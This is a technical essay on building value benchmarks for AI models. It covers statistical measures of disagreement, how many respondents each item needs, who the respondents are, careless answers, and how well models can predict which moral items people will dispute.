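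For moral questions, the Opposition Index has an advantage over nDFU. Suppose half the respondents call an act completely wrong and half call it neither wrong nor acceptable. The two peaks give an nDFU of 1, but the Opposition Index is 0 because nobody called the act acceptable. This would not count as disagreement under the RAND/UCLA rule either, which is based on the number of ratings at each end of the scale.

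Zhang and Çöltekin designed their index for datasets with only about five raters per item, where standard statistical tests for two peaks are unreliable. In one of their examples, six annotators judged a joke that April Fools' Day is the one day when fake news is acceptable. Three rated it offensive and three did not, which gives an index of 1. The index can be calculated from six answers, but that doesn't make the six annotators representative of the public.

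### How few answers mislead

An item that 70% of the population would call "acceptable" and 30% "wrong" is contested by the 80% standard. But if five random respondents answer, at least four will agree about 56% of the time, so the item will pass as high-consensus. All five will agree about 17% of the time. With 25 respondents, the "acceptable" side will still reach 80% about 19% of the time.

Failing to flag an item like this is a miss, and flagging an item that is not really contested is a false alarm. If the true split is 90/10, agreement falls below 80% about 8% of the time with five respondents and about 3% of the time with 25.

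Misses do more damage to the benchmark, because a missed item never reaches deliberation. False alarms mostly waste money, but they can waste a lot because there are so many high-consensus items. Suppose a pool has 800 items with a true split of 90/10 and 200 with a true split of 70/30. With five respondents per item, the rule would flag about 153 items, 65 of them false alarms, and would miss 112 of the 200 contested items.

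Many existing datasets have about this few annotations per item. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) uses a hate speech dataset with about 3.1 annotations per post and an emotion dataset with about 3.6. Russo and colleagues have 32 judgments per dilemma on average, which is much better, but they sort dilemmas into bands ten percentage points wide. Even with 32 random respondents, a dilemma whose true majority share is 75% would be put in the wrong band about half the time.

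Two studies suggest how many answers per item are enough. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, studied 3,113 items on which 100 people each judged whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli trained models on smaller samples of those answers. With about 10 annotators per item, the models matched the overall spread of answers nearly as well as they could with 100. They needed about 20 to 50 to learn which items people disagree about, which is what flagging depends on. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos similarly found that their polarisation estimates grew steadier up to about 20 annotators per item and improved little after that. Neither study used moral questions, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

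### Asking more people near the threshold

Designers can save money by asking more people only where the first answers leave doubt. Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *How Many Workers to Ask?*, give a rule of this kind for paid crowdsourcing. After t answers to a two-option question, the system stops if

|votes for A − votes for B| ≥ C√t − εt

The designers set C according to how much certainty they want, and ε makes the system stop collecting answers on very close questions. With C = 2 and ε = 0.25, the system needs a lead of 3 votes to stop after 4 answers and 4 votes to stop after 16, and it always stops after 64. On one set of 800 questions, adaptive stopping used an average of about 6 answers per question and was as accurate as using 10 for each.

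Abraham and colleagues wanted to know which answer was ahead, so their rule collects the most answers on evenly split items. Flagging depends instead on whether agreement reaches the 80% threshold. A 50/50 item is far enough from 80% to settle with few answers, so the extra answers should go to items close to the threshold, such as those at 75% or 85%.

For the same reason, advice from ordinary labelling can underestimate how many answers are needed here. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) concludes that three annotations usually suffice, rising to seven if the first ones are split. That may be enough to find the more popular label, but three people would all give the same answer to a 70/30 item 37% of the time.

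Suppose instead that 25 people answer every item, and 50 more answer any item on which 72% to 84% of the first 25 agreed. In the invented pool of 1,000 items, about 283 would go to the second stage, for an average of 39 answers per item.

| Survey plan | Misses (true split 70/30) | False alarms (true split 90/10) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 answers per item | 56% | 8% |
| 25 answers per item | 19% | 3% |
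| 39 answers per item | 7% | 4% |
| 25 answers, then 50 more near the threshold | 6% | 0.4% |

Most of the improvement in misses comes from having more answers, and a flat 39 answers per item does nearly as well as the adaptive plan. The adaptive plan's clear advantage is in false alarms. The plan should help more in a pool with fewer borderline items, since fewer items would need the second stage.

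In simulations on emotion and dialogue data, *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that spreading a fixed budget of answers evenly over items worked better than concentrating it on a smaller set at all 15 budget levels tested. The goal there was to predict how a whole panel would answer across many items, whereas here it is to place each item on one side of a threshold. The result is still a good reason to give every item a decent first sample before collecting more answers on a few.

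### Who answers

Collecting more answers from the same kind of people doesn't fix a narrow pool of respondents. Suppose 85% of respondents belong to a group in which 95% find an act acceptable, and 15% belong to a group in which only 20% do. Overall agreement is about 84%, so the item is classed as high-consensus even though most of the smaller group disagrees.

Content moderation and AI safety research contain real cases of annotators from different regions or countries disagreeing about the same items. *D3CODE* (2024) lists comments that most annotators in some world regions labelled offensive and most in other regions did not. *Multi3Hate* (2024) reports that Chinese annotators labelled about 63% of a set of items as hate speech, while American annotators labelled 51% of the same items as hate speech.

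In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) combined eight safety datasets that recorded where raters came from and grouped countries into cultural zones based on the World Values Survey. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's zone helped predict their ratings even after accounting for age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that a culturally narrow pool would label about 10% of items "safe" even though raters from some part of the world find them unsafe. However, zone accounted for only about 5% of the variation between raters on average, so people from the same culture still differ a great deal. Replacing one country's respondents with another's would change some flags, but a mixed pool would still need many respondents per item.

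The obvious remedy is to calculate the measure separately for each group and flag an item if any large group is divided or if groups lean opposite ways. Choosing the groups is harder, because checking one trait at a time can miss differences that appear when traits are combined. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports the ratio of raters' agreement within their own group to their agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.03 for Generation Z raters as a whole, so age alone hardly mattered, but it was 1.38 for Black Generation Z raters.

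Small groups also bring back the sampling problem. If 25 respondents fall into five groups of five, each group's result is as unreliable as a five-person survey, and running five checks per item produces more false alarms than running one. Designers should therefore choose a few groups in advance and recruit at least about 20 people from each.

### The 2026 study of annotator pools

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) directly tested whether a different pool of annotators gives different labels. Its main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons between responses from six chatbots, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, so the expert majority label often depended on a tie-breaking rule. The main analysis avoids this by using only the 2,885 items on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts.

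The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of those items, and the two pools picked opposite winners on 9.2%. In a second dataset, with 246 comparable items, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% of items and picked opposite winners on 8.5%. Yet in both datasets, the two pools' labels ranked the six chatbots in the same order.

Jha warns against being much reassured by the identical rankings. When Jha resampled the MultiPref items, at least one chatbot changed rank 28% of the time. Jha estimates that this would happen 86% of the time on a leaderboard of ten models with the same range of scores. The identical rankings are even less reassuring about flagging, because each item is flagged individually, so errors on different items can't cancel out.

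The item-level figures also need some caution, because with two people per pool, chance alone produces many reversals. If experts and crowdworkers held identical views and each pool split 70/30 on an item, a unanimous pair of experts and a unanimous pair of crowdworkers would still contradict each other 26% of the time. The 9.2% therefore mixes real differences between pools with sampling error, and two annotators per pool are too few to separate them. A value benchmark could test this better by giving the same items to two pools of 50 and comparing the differences between them with those between random halves of one pool.

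### Careless answers

Careless answers push an item towards an even split, which looks like disagreement. If the true split is 90/10 but a fifth of respondents click at random, the survey will show about 82/18. With 25 respondents per item, this raises the chance of wrongly flagging the item as contested from 3% to 29%. A larger sample doesn't remove this bias, because the share of careless respondents stays the same.

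Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate the sources of error with a simple model:

answer = true label + item difficulty + the person's stable tendency + momentary noise

A difficult item misleads even attentive people. A stable tendency, such as strictness, affects a person's answers in the same way each time. Momentary noise from fatigue or distraction can make a person answer the same question differently on two occasions. For questions of value, Chew and colleagues extend the model so that the true label can differ from person to person.

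Asking each person a few items twice is the most direct check for careless answering. If a fifth of respondents click at random on yes/no items, that alone will change about 10% of all repeated answers. Attentive people who are torn will also change some answers, so designers should repeat mainly easy items, or ask people for a range of acceptable ratings to show their uncertainty directly.

*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, doesn't measure how much disagreement is careless, because it has no category for misclicks or inattention. Xu and colleagues cite it as showing that annotation error explains fewer than 25% of the disagreements in two preference datasets. But the errors Zhang and colleagues counted are flaws in the chatbots' responses, such as invented facts, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently.

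If designers screen out careless respondents by removing people who often disagree with the majority, they will also remove sincere minorities and make contested items look settled. Davani and colleagues cite a study in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers about hate speech. A filter based on agreement would have treated the activists as bad annotators. Attention checks and repeated items are safer, because people can pass them whatever their views.

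An annotator's unusual habits can also look like disagreement. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes one annotator who supplied a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. If analysts read each blank as "no emotion", this person will seem to disagree with colleagues on many items, even though they may all see the texts the same way. In one of the datasets it examines, annotators could mark an example as very unclear, and they did so in 3,411 of 211,225 records. A similar option in a value survey would keep some blanks and guesses out of the disagreement score.

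### What a flagging rule must state

The exact wording of the agreement threshold can change which items go to deliberation. With five respondents, a 4-to-1 split counts as agreement if the threshold is "at least 80%", but "more than 80%" requires unanimity. Requiring unanimity cuts the chance of missing a 70/30 item from 56% to 17%, but raises the chance of a false alarm on a 90/10 item from 8% to 41%. The definition of disagreement matters as much. Zhang and colleagues count 39% of MultiPref pairs as disagreements under their main definition, but only 11% if annotators must strongly prefer opposite responses.

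For someone else to reproduce the flags, the rule has to state:

- who the respondents were, how the designers recruited them and whether they weighted the answers
- the exact question and options, and how "don't know", "unclear" and blank answers count
- how many people answered each item, and when the designers asked for more
- the measure and its formula, including which ratings count as low, middle and high
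- the threshold, and what happens to an item exactly on it
- which groups the designers checked separately, and the smallest group they accepted
- which respondents they removed, and on what evidence
- any other route to deliberation, such as a reader's judgment that an item depends on facts.

A complete rule for yes/no items might read: "Survey 25 adults from a national panel on each item, after removing anyone who fails two attention checks. Count 'unclear' as an answer. If the most common answer gets between 72% and 84% of responses, survey 50 more adults. Flag the item if that answer's final share is below 80%." Anyone with the individual answers could apply this rule and get the same list of flagged items. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) relays the advice to publish individual answers along with the final labels. Users who prefer another threshold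 or measure can then also see which items would change status.

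## Can contested items be predicted before anyone is surveyed?

Software can predict to some extent which items people will disagree about. Its rankings of items by likely disagreement are better than chance, but the systems researchers have tested still miss many contested items. Predictions are therefore more useful for deciding where to collect extra survey answers than for replacing the survey.

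The attraction is the saving. Surveying 1,000 items with 25 respondents each takes 25,000 answers, and most of them confirm that people agree. Researchers have tried three ways to find the divisive items sooner:

- Train a model on past items and the spread of answers to each, so that it predicts the spread for a new item.
- Train a model to predict how each respondent would answer, then count how often the predictions clash.
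- Put the item to several language models, or to one model many times, and treat differences between the outputs as a sign that people would differ too.

Most of the evidence comes from content moderation and other text labelling, so it carries over to moral questions only by analogy.

### Learning from the spread of past answers

An early example is *Predicting worker disagreement for more effective crowd labeling* (2018), by Räbiger, Gezici and colleagues. They started with 500 tweets about the first debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, each labelled for sentiment by 4 to 30 crowdworkers. One tweet that divided the workers was a joke that the moderator should ask whether a hot dog is a sandwich. The researchers trained a model to predict disagreement from a tweet's wording and applied it to another 19,500 tweets. Under their scheme, ordinary workers label only the tweets that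 look clear, and whoever runs the project can send the rest to experts or handle them another way.

Removing the divisive tweets from the training data improved a sentiment classifier, but buying more labels for them did not. A value benchmark has to keep its divisive items because they are part of what it should measure. Still, the lack of improvement from extra labels suggests that more votes don't settle a real division.

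Disagreement is hard to learn as a single category because its causes have little in common. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, identified ten causes, including vague words and gaps in the instructions. In one of their examples, a speaker complains that a venue isn't large enough and that about 40,000 people squeezed in. The annotators had no shared standard for "many", so three thought it followed that the venue "doesn't hold many people" and two thought this contradicted the text.

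Predictors that flag contested items are often scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged items that are contested) with recall (the share of contested items that are flagged). Jiang and de Marneffe report that an early attempt to predict a "complicated" class in sentiment data scored only 0.16, and that later work on inference between sentences scored 0.62 to 0.67. They also point out that a flag alone doesn't show which answers people are torn between. A model that predicts every answer people might defend is more informative, and a benchmark team could use its output to brief a discussion group.

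The test most like a value benchmark is in *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025), which studies the human values that annotators see behind arguments about public issues. One reader might link the case for a multi-party system to equal opportunity, and another to achievement and personal security. The paper compares models that predict disagreement directly with models that predict each of four annotators' labels and then look for differences. Direct prediction reached an average F1 of 0.65 to 0.80, depending on the method. The annotator-by-annotator models reached only 0.25 to 0.36, below the 0.51 from random flagging.

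Predicting people's answers one at a time can easily hide disagreement. Suppose each of four annotators has a 40% chance of seeing a given value in an argument. The best single guess for each is "no", so the model predicts four identical answers. Yet if they answer independently, there is an 84% chance that they won't all agree. The size of the gap should be read with some caution, because the team balanced the data for the direct models by adding paraphrases and couldn't do the same for the others.

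### Predicting each person: Venire

Direct prediction requires several answers to every training item, and many organisations have only one. On Reddit, for example, a single volunteer moderator usually decides whether a comment breaks a community's rules. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns from records of such single decisions and recommends which cases a panel of moderators should review. The system is meant to reduce inconsistency. In two earlier studies, moderators' judgments of the same comments differed in 13% to 28% of cases, depending on the comparison.

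Venire uses BERT, a small language model from 2018. Venire puts a code for a particular rater in front of each comment and trains the model to predict that rater's decision. For a new comment, it runs the model once for each of many raters. The disagreement score is the chance that two of these predictions, picked at random, differ.

Koshy and colleagues' first test used 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people from a pool of 17,280 raters had rated the toxicity of each comment. The researchers turned the ratings into "toxic" or "not toxic" and called a comment low-consensus if the five split 3 to 2, which happened on 30% of comments. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen low-consensus comment gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen high-consensus one. Guessing gives 0.5. The model reached 0.69 when it simulated 100 random raters,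 and 0.74 when it simulated the five people who had rated the comment.

A score of 0.69 is modest. At the threshold the researchers chose, the version with random raters flagged 43% of the low-consensus comments, and 55% of the comments it flagged were low-consensus. It classified 70% of all comments correctly, the same share as a rule that never flags anything, because 70% of the comments were high-consensus. Part of the shortfall comes from the test, because even perfect knowledge of public opinion would not predict every 3-to-2 split among five raters.

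The second test was closer to real moderation. The researchers asked 34 participants recruited through Prolific to apply a rule against rudeness from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView debating community. The model was trained on 3,280 comments with one label each and tested on 200 comments with ten labels each. AUROC fell to about 0.63, and the model predicted disagreement about as accurately as the participants did. The new dataset was smaller, had only one label per training comment and involved a different task, so it's unclear which difference caused the drop. A team building its first value benchmark would probably have even less training data.

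### Why sending the most divided cases to panels helped so little

Koshy and colleagues then simulated the effect on decisions. One randomly chosen rater first decides each comment. A routing strategy then ranks the comments and sends those at the top to a panel, where a second rater votes and a third breaks any tie, all without discussion. They counted how often the final decision matched the majority of all the comment's raters, and how often a panel revealed a dissenting vote.

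The best strategy prioritized comments where the first rater disagreed with the model's predicted majority. Sending just over 30% of comments to panels achieved nearly the same consistency as sending all of them on the toxicity data, while the Prolific data required about 60%.

In a study by Koshy and colleagues, ranking comments by predicted disagreement exposed more disputes than random selection, but it did not seem to make decisions more consistent. The researchers also write that every strategy beat random selection on both measures, so any gain in consistency was probably small. The strategy based on the predicted majority did better, even at exposing disputes.

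The result makes sense given what a panel can do. The panel in the table is assumed to be three of a comment's five raters.

| Split among the five raters | One rater matches the majority | Panel of three matches the majority | Panel matches, if the first rater was in the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 100% | 100% | – |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 to 2 | 60% | 70% | 50% |

A panel raises the chance of reaching the majority's decision by 20 percentage points on a 4-to-1 comment, but by only 10 on a 3-to-2 comment. When the first rater on a 3-to-2 comment is already in the majority, the other two panellists will outvote them one time in six. A queue ordered by predicted disagreement therefore puts 3-to-2 comments near the top, even though they gain less from extra votes than 4-to-1 comments do. Looking for first decisions that seem out of line finds cases where the first rater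 was the lone dissenter on a 4-to-1 comment, which a panel always corrects.

Venire shows that the items people disagree about most can be quite different from the items a costly procedure improves most. A value benchmark may still be right to deliberate on its contested items, because extra votes on an evenly split moral question only confirm the split, whereas a briefing and a discussion might change people's answers. Designers who want to document controversy should flag items by predicted disagreement, while those who want to correct as many labels as possible should rank items by how likely deliberation is to change the label.

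Predicting that change would require a large record of past deliberations. The 65 questions in *DeliberationBench* are too few to train a useful model, so for now most teams will have to use disagreement as a proxy. They should at least record how much each label changes during deliberation, so that the data can be used to build a later version of the benchmark.

Venire's better strategy also needs a human answer first, so it doesn't strictly predict contested items before anyone is surveyed. It could still make a small survey more reliable. For example, if four of an item's first five respondents call an act acceptable but a model predicts that most people would call it wrong, the item should get more respondents before it is classed as high-consensus.

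The finished version of Venire kept both alerts: one recommends a panel when it predicts that no side will reach 70% of the moderators, and the other when it predicts that at least 80% will disagree with the decision just entered. Koshy and colleagues kept the first because the most divisive cases may be worth discussing even if a vote won't settle them. That reason applies more strongly to a benchmark, where discussion is the purpose of the expensive step.

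### Routing by expected gain

Newer annotation systems calculate the expected gain explicitly. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) routes e-commerce items to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model for labeling. It predicts how likely each model is to match the human label, and uses the slower one only when its advantage is large enough to justify the cost. An item that both models would probably get wrong therefore goes to the faster model, even if the item looks highly uncertain.

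The same idea has reached comparisons between pairs of chatbot responses. Miranda and colleagues proposed a division of labour in *Hybrid Preferences* (2025): people label selected comparisons and an AI system labels the rest. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, build on this with a rule for choosing the comparisons. A base model estimates the probability p that a given person prefers the first response. Several other models make their own estimates, with average m. The expected squared error of the base model's label is then

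m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p² = (p − m)² + m(1 − m)

The right-hand side separates two reasons to ask a person. The first term is large when the base model's estimate is far from the other models' average, and the second is large when that average is close to an even chance. If the base model gives 0.9 and the others also average 0.9, the expected error is 0.09. If the others average 0.5 instead, it rises to 0.41. If the base model gives 0.5, the expected error is 0.25 whatever the others average. The rule therefore ranks a confident label that other models contradict above an uncertain one, much as Venire's better strategy selects decisions that seem out of line.

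Ding and colleagues also give extra weight to people whose preferences the AI labels represent badly, and to any group the designers choose to favour. With both priorities applied, human labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on the true labels. The preferences in that experiment were synthetic, so real people may be harder to predict. The weighting still matters for value benchmarks, because routing based only on average error can miss a small group whose answers the models consistently get wrong.

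Both systems assume that each item has a correct label, such as the human label for a product or one person's actual preference, and neither was designed to find moral controversy. To use them on contested moral items, the designers would first have to define what counts as a gain. *JABER* (2026), a system for checking existing labels, can leave an item unresolved, which would suit contested moral items. It can also accept the label, ask for another judgment, relabel the item or send it to arbitration.

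### Disagreement between language models

The predictor that takes the least effort needs no training data. Benchmark designers give each item to several language models and flag the ones that get different answers.

The best evidence for this approach is *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* by Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026). They took 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies and had 13 language models classify them using written rules. The three authors classified the same texts without discussing them. Like Venire, they measured disagreement between models as the chance that two random answers differ. In the seven studies where the human coders were more consistent, model disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts the coders agreed about and 0.250 on texts they disagreed about. The results for the other seven studies were similar. Two dissenting models out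 of 13 would produce a value of roughly 0.25, so a cautious rule would have to flag texts even when only a small minority of models dissent.

The researchers also tested the link in the other direction, from model disagreement to human disagreement. They gave 165 crowdworkers the texts on which the models had agreed most and least, and the workers disagreed more about the texts on which the models had agreed least.

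Much of this disagreement came from unclear rules. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one study, agreement between the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Disagreement between models may therefore be most useful before the survey, for finding badly worded items. If the models still disagree after an item is rewritten, the item is more likely to reflect real moral disagreement, though confirming this takes human answers.

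*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* used model disagreement to choose which items experts should label. Six models labelled 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions. Experts then labelled some of the remarks the models disagreed on most and explained their reasons, and a language model used those explanations to rewrite the labelling instructions. Models following the new instructions matched expert labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% when they followed instructions that experts had refined over six months. The researchers chose models from different companies after finding that the choice of model affected the answers more than telling a model to act as a particular kind of expert did.

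Role-playing copies of one model seem to be a weaker substitute. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave five copies of a model different outlooks, such as a focus on harm or on free expression. Each copy read 600 posts from a hate speech dataset, decided whether each post should be removed, and wrote out its reasoning. Wawer and Chudziak then sorted the posts by whether the copies' decisions agreed and whether their reasoning was similar.

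| Decisions | Reasoning | Posts | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Different | 118 | 0.351 |
| Agree | Similar | 24 | 0.638 |
| Differ | Different | 382 | 0.751 |
| Differ | Similar | 76 | 0.782 |

The posts are sorted this way because the two groups may need different handling. When the copies describe a post in the same way but reach different decisions, the difference probably lies in how values are weighted, and a person should decide. A post that they describe differently may be ambiguous, and more context might help. However, human disagreement was nearly the same in the two groups (0.782 and 0.751), so the experiment doesn't confirm that they differ in kind.

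The sorting saved little work when used to flag posts. Its F1 score for finding the third of posts that people disagreed about most was 0.548, compared with 0.503 for a rule based only on how much the reasoning differed. Flagging every post would have scored 0.50. The sorting's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 70% of posts to catch 85% of the most disputed ones.

### Asking a model how people will split

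A designer can also ask a language model directly what share of people would give each answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares 60 ways of doing this, which differ in model size, the kind of reasoning, whether the prompt includes examples, and how the model expresses its prediction. The tasks were detecting hate speech, classifying emotions and judging which chatbot response was more helpful.

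Asking the model for a percentage tracked human disagreement more closely than asking it ten times and counting the answers in 95% of the matched comparisons. The repeated runs did worse because their prompt asked for the most likely human label. If a model estimates that 60% of people would call a post hateful, "hateful" is the right response every time, and ten identical responses make a divided item look settled. A benchmark team that uses repeated samples to detect disagreement can miss divided items in the same way.

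Models trained mainly on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, did worse on divided items than comparable models without that training, beating them in only 18% of comparisons. In a small sample of cases, Ni and colleagues found that these models tended to treat all annotators as applying the guidelines in the same way, while the others took people's different backgrounds into account. Models without that training did better when they wrote out their reasoning first, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

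The best language models' predictions of human disagreement correlated with actual disagreement at 0.18 to 0.46, depending on the dataset. Small models trained on thousands of human answers did better on hate speech and emotions, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.55, but failed on chatbot responses, where the correlation was 0.02 or less. All the language models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones may do better, although in this study, increasing model size improved predictions of the majority answer more than predictions of how divided people were.

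### Models that agree where people do not

Every method based on language models can make a contested item look settled, because models can give uniform answers to a question that divides people. The models that Russo and colleagues tested often did this.

Reward models, which score chatbot responses during training, have a similar fault. Zhang and colleagues found in *Diverging Preferences* that these models preferred one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. One leading reward model gave its preferred response a 76% chance of winning even on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. The researchers then trained reward models on every annotator's answer to predict a range of scores for each response, which raised AUROC for detecting divisive pairs by 0.16. They also used the method to find divisive prompts in an existing chatbot benchmark. Much of the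 fault therefore comes from training models towards a single answer.

Models can agree more often on the items that people disagree about more. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) asked people and models to identify passages that use moral values to press a demand. The models agreed on 43% of the moralizing passages and 24% of the others, while the human annotators agreed on 22% and 57%. This is probably because models rely on surface cues such as moral vocabulary, while people also pick up implicit meaning. On a task like this, treating agreement between models as consensus would miss many of the passages that most need discussion. In Wawer and Chudziak's study, all the copies agreed for similar reasons on 24 posts, but people disagreed about those posts almost as much as about the ones that divided the copies. The study's default rule would have settled the 24 posts automatically.

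*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) provides more reassuring evidence. Five models rated moral stories, and their median rating tracked human judgment. The researchers checked whether the models agreed closely with one another while drifting away from people, and found the opposite. But that check covered only 20 stories, and the result may depend on the task.

As a precaution, designers should use predictions only to add scrutiny, never to remove it. They can survey more people about an item or send it to deliberation if models disagree about it, but should still give it the ordinary survey if models agree. A false alarm then wastes some money, while a contested item that the predictor misses gets the same survey it would have had without the predictor. Designers who want to rely on predictions more should first survey a random sample of items and check how many contested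 ones the predictor misses. Nakamura and colleagues also advise dropping any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another, because its dissent may only reflect poor ability.

### When the flagging model is also the one on test

A second problem arises when the models that select the items later take the benchmark. Anthropic's stress tests of model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave, show how easily this can happen. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following a user's instructions and being honest with a company's board. They scored the responses of 12 models from 0 to 6 by how strongly each favoured either value, and measured disagreement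 by the standard deviation of the scores. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

The method worked well for finding faults in a specification. OpenAI's five models all broke OpenAI's specification on 0.7% of the requests that divided them least and 9.7% of those that divided them most. Many of these cases exposed principles that contradict each other or that readers can interpret in several ways. But nobody asked the public about the requests, so the results can't show whether the same ones divide people. The judges were language models, and any two of them agreed on only about 70% of verdicts.

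Zhang, Sleight and colleagues then used the divergent requests to describe the 12 models' characters. Three of the 12 had also written the requests, and one of those three had helped to score the responses. Reusing models in this way is reasonable for a study of how models differ, but it would be a serious flaw in a benchmark that scores models against people. If 12 models split evenly on a yes/no item, six of them must fail it, whatever label people give. Selecting items by model disagreement would also miss any item on which all 12 make the same mistake.

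The effect is clearest when only one model flags items. Suppose models A and B each match the survey majority on 800 of 1,000 yes/no items, and their errors are unrelated. The designers flag the 200 items on which A disagrees with the majority, and deliberation reverses the majority label on 30% of them.

| | Matches on the 200 flagged items, after deliberation | Matches on all 1,000 items, before | Matches on all 1,000 items, after |
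|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 (30%) | 800 | 860 |
| Model B | 124 (62%) | 800 | 764 |

On the deliberated items alone, A looks far worse than B, because the designers picked those items for A's apparent mistakes. On the whole benchmark, A looks far better, because the designers reopened every item A had got wrong and none it had got right, so its score could only rise. These numbers are invented and the rule is extreme, but any rule that depends on a tested model's answers can distort the comparison in the same way.

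A real dataset shows the distortion on the selected items. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) relabelled short texts for what they reveal about the speaker, such as age or diet. To save effort, they selected about two texts on which a language model had disagreed with the old labels for every one on which it had agreed. Four language models scored substantially lower on the relabelled set than on a fuller set that added back texts with their original labels. Some of the gap may come from the older labels, but the selection had clearly made the test harder for models.

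Using different models for flagging and testing removes the most direct form of the problem, but models from one developer, or models trained on similar data, may still share mistakes. So the designers should name the flagging models and finalize the list of flagged items before testing begins. Where possible, they should use human survey answers to make the final decision about which items go to deliberation. If they have to test a flagging model, they should base its score on randomly chosen items.

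## Which contested items does deliberation settle?

Deliberation works best when people can appeal to a shared standard, such as an agreed rule or a detail in the text that one of them missed. It works less well when they define the key word differently or weigh the same considerations differently. A flagging rule can't separate these cases because it only detects that answers are divided. A team that sends every flagged item to a group will discuss some items that only needed another sentence of context and others on which people will stay divided.

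Most of the evidence comes from paid workers who label words, reviews and online comments. A few experiments used moral questions, but their discussions were far shorter than those in a deliberative poll.

### Measuring ambiguity and disagreement separately

*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) describes a procedure that chooses a remedy for each item based on why people are uncertain about it. Respondents mark a range of ratings they would accept instead of a single rating. Someone who finds an item unclear will mark a wide range, so items with wide ranges get more context. People who disagree will mark ranges in different places, so items with conflicting ranges go to a discussion group.

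Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1. The ambiguity score is the average width of the ranges:

ambiguity = average of (upper end − lower end)

Disagreement is harder to measure, because wide ranges tend to overlap by chance. Chen and Zhang therefore count only the overlap beyond what chance would produce. For two people, A and B:

A's agreement with B = (length of the overlap ÷ width of A's range) − width of B's range

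The subtracted term is roughly the share of A's range that B's range would cover if B's range were placed at random on the scale. With more than two people, each person's total is the sum of their agreement scores with all the others. The disagreement score is the negative of the average total, so a positive score means the ranges overlap less than they would by chance.

For example, A would accept any rating from 0.2 to 0.4 for telling a white lie, and B any rating from 0.3 to 0.7. The ranges are 0.2 and 0.4 wide, so ambiguity is 0.3. They overlap from 0.3 to 0.4, which is half of A's range and a quarter of B's. A's agreement with B is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and B's agreement with A is 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05. The disagreement score is −0.075, so the two agree slightly more than expected by chance.

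Four more invented pairs show how the scores behave.

| Pair | A's range | B's range | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure and agreed | 0.7–0.8 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.10 | −0.90 |
| Unsure, with similar views | 0.2–0.8 | 0.3–0.9 | 0.60 | −0.23 |
| Sure and opposed | 0.1–0.2 | 0.8–0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unsure, with ranges that just miss | 0–0.5 | 0.5–1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last two rows, the pair with firm and opposite views gets a much lower disagreement score than the pair with vague views that just fail to overlap. This is because when two ranges don't overlap, the formula reduces to their average width, and the distance between them makes no difference. This is a problem for moral questions, since an item like doctor-assisted suicide, on which many people are probably certain, could rank below one on which people have only vague views. A value benchmark could keep the range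 question and the ambiguity score, but calculate disagreement from the midpoints of the ranges with a polarisation measure such as the Opposition Index.

### Guidelines written by a discussion group

Chen and Zhang tested the procedure on 50 word pairs, which workers rated for similarity, and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which workers rated for toxicity. Different groups of workers rated the items as they stood, with added context, and with new guidelines. The context was an example sentence for each word or, for each comment, the earlier comment it replied to. In each version, 25 workers rated ten items each, which gave about five ratings per item.

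Other workers produced the guidelines by discussing the items in live chats of two or three people. Before leaving a chat, they had to propose a general guideline that would prevent similar disagreements. One group decided that opposites such as "light" and "dark" count as similar. Another decided that statements about policies, rather than people, are not toxic.

On the most disputed 10% of items, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. On the most ambiguous 10%, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. But 10% of 50 items is only five, and items chosen for extreme scores tend to score less extremely when remeasured, even if nothing has changed. Context provides a partial check on this effect, since it did not significantly reduce disagreement on the same disputed items.

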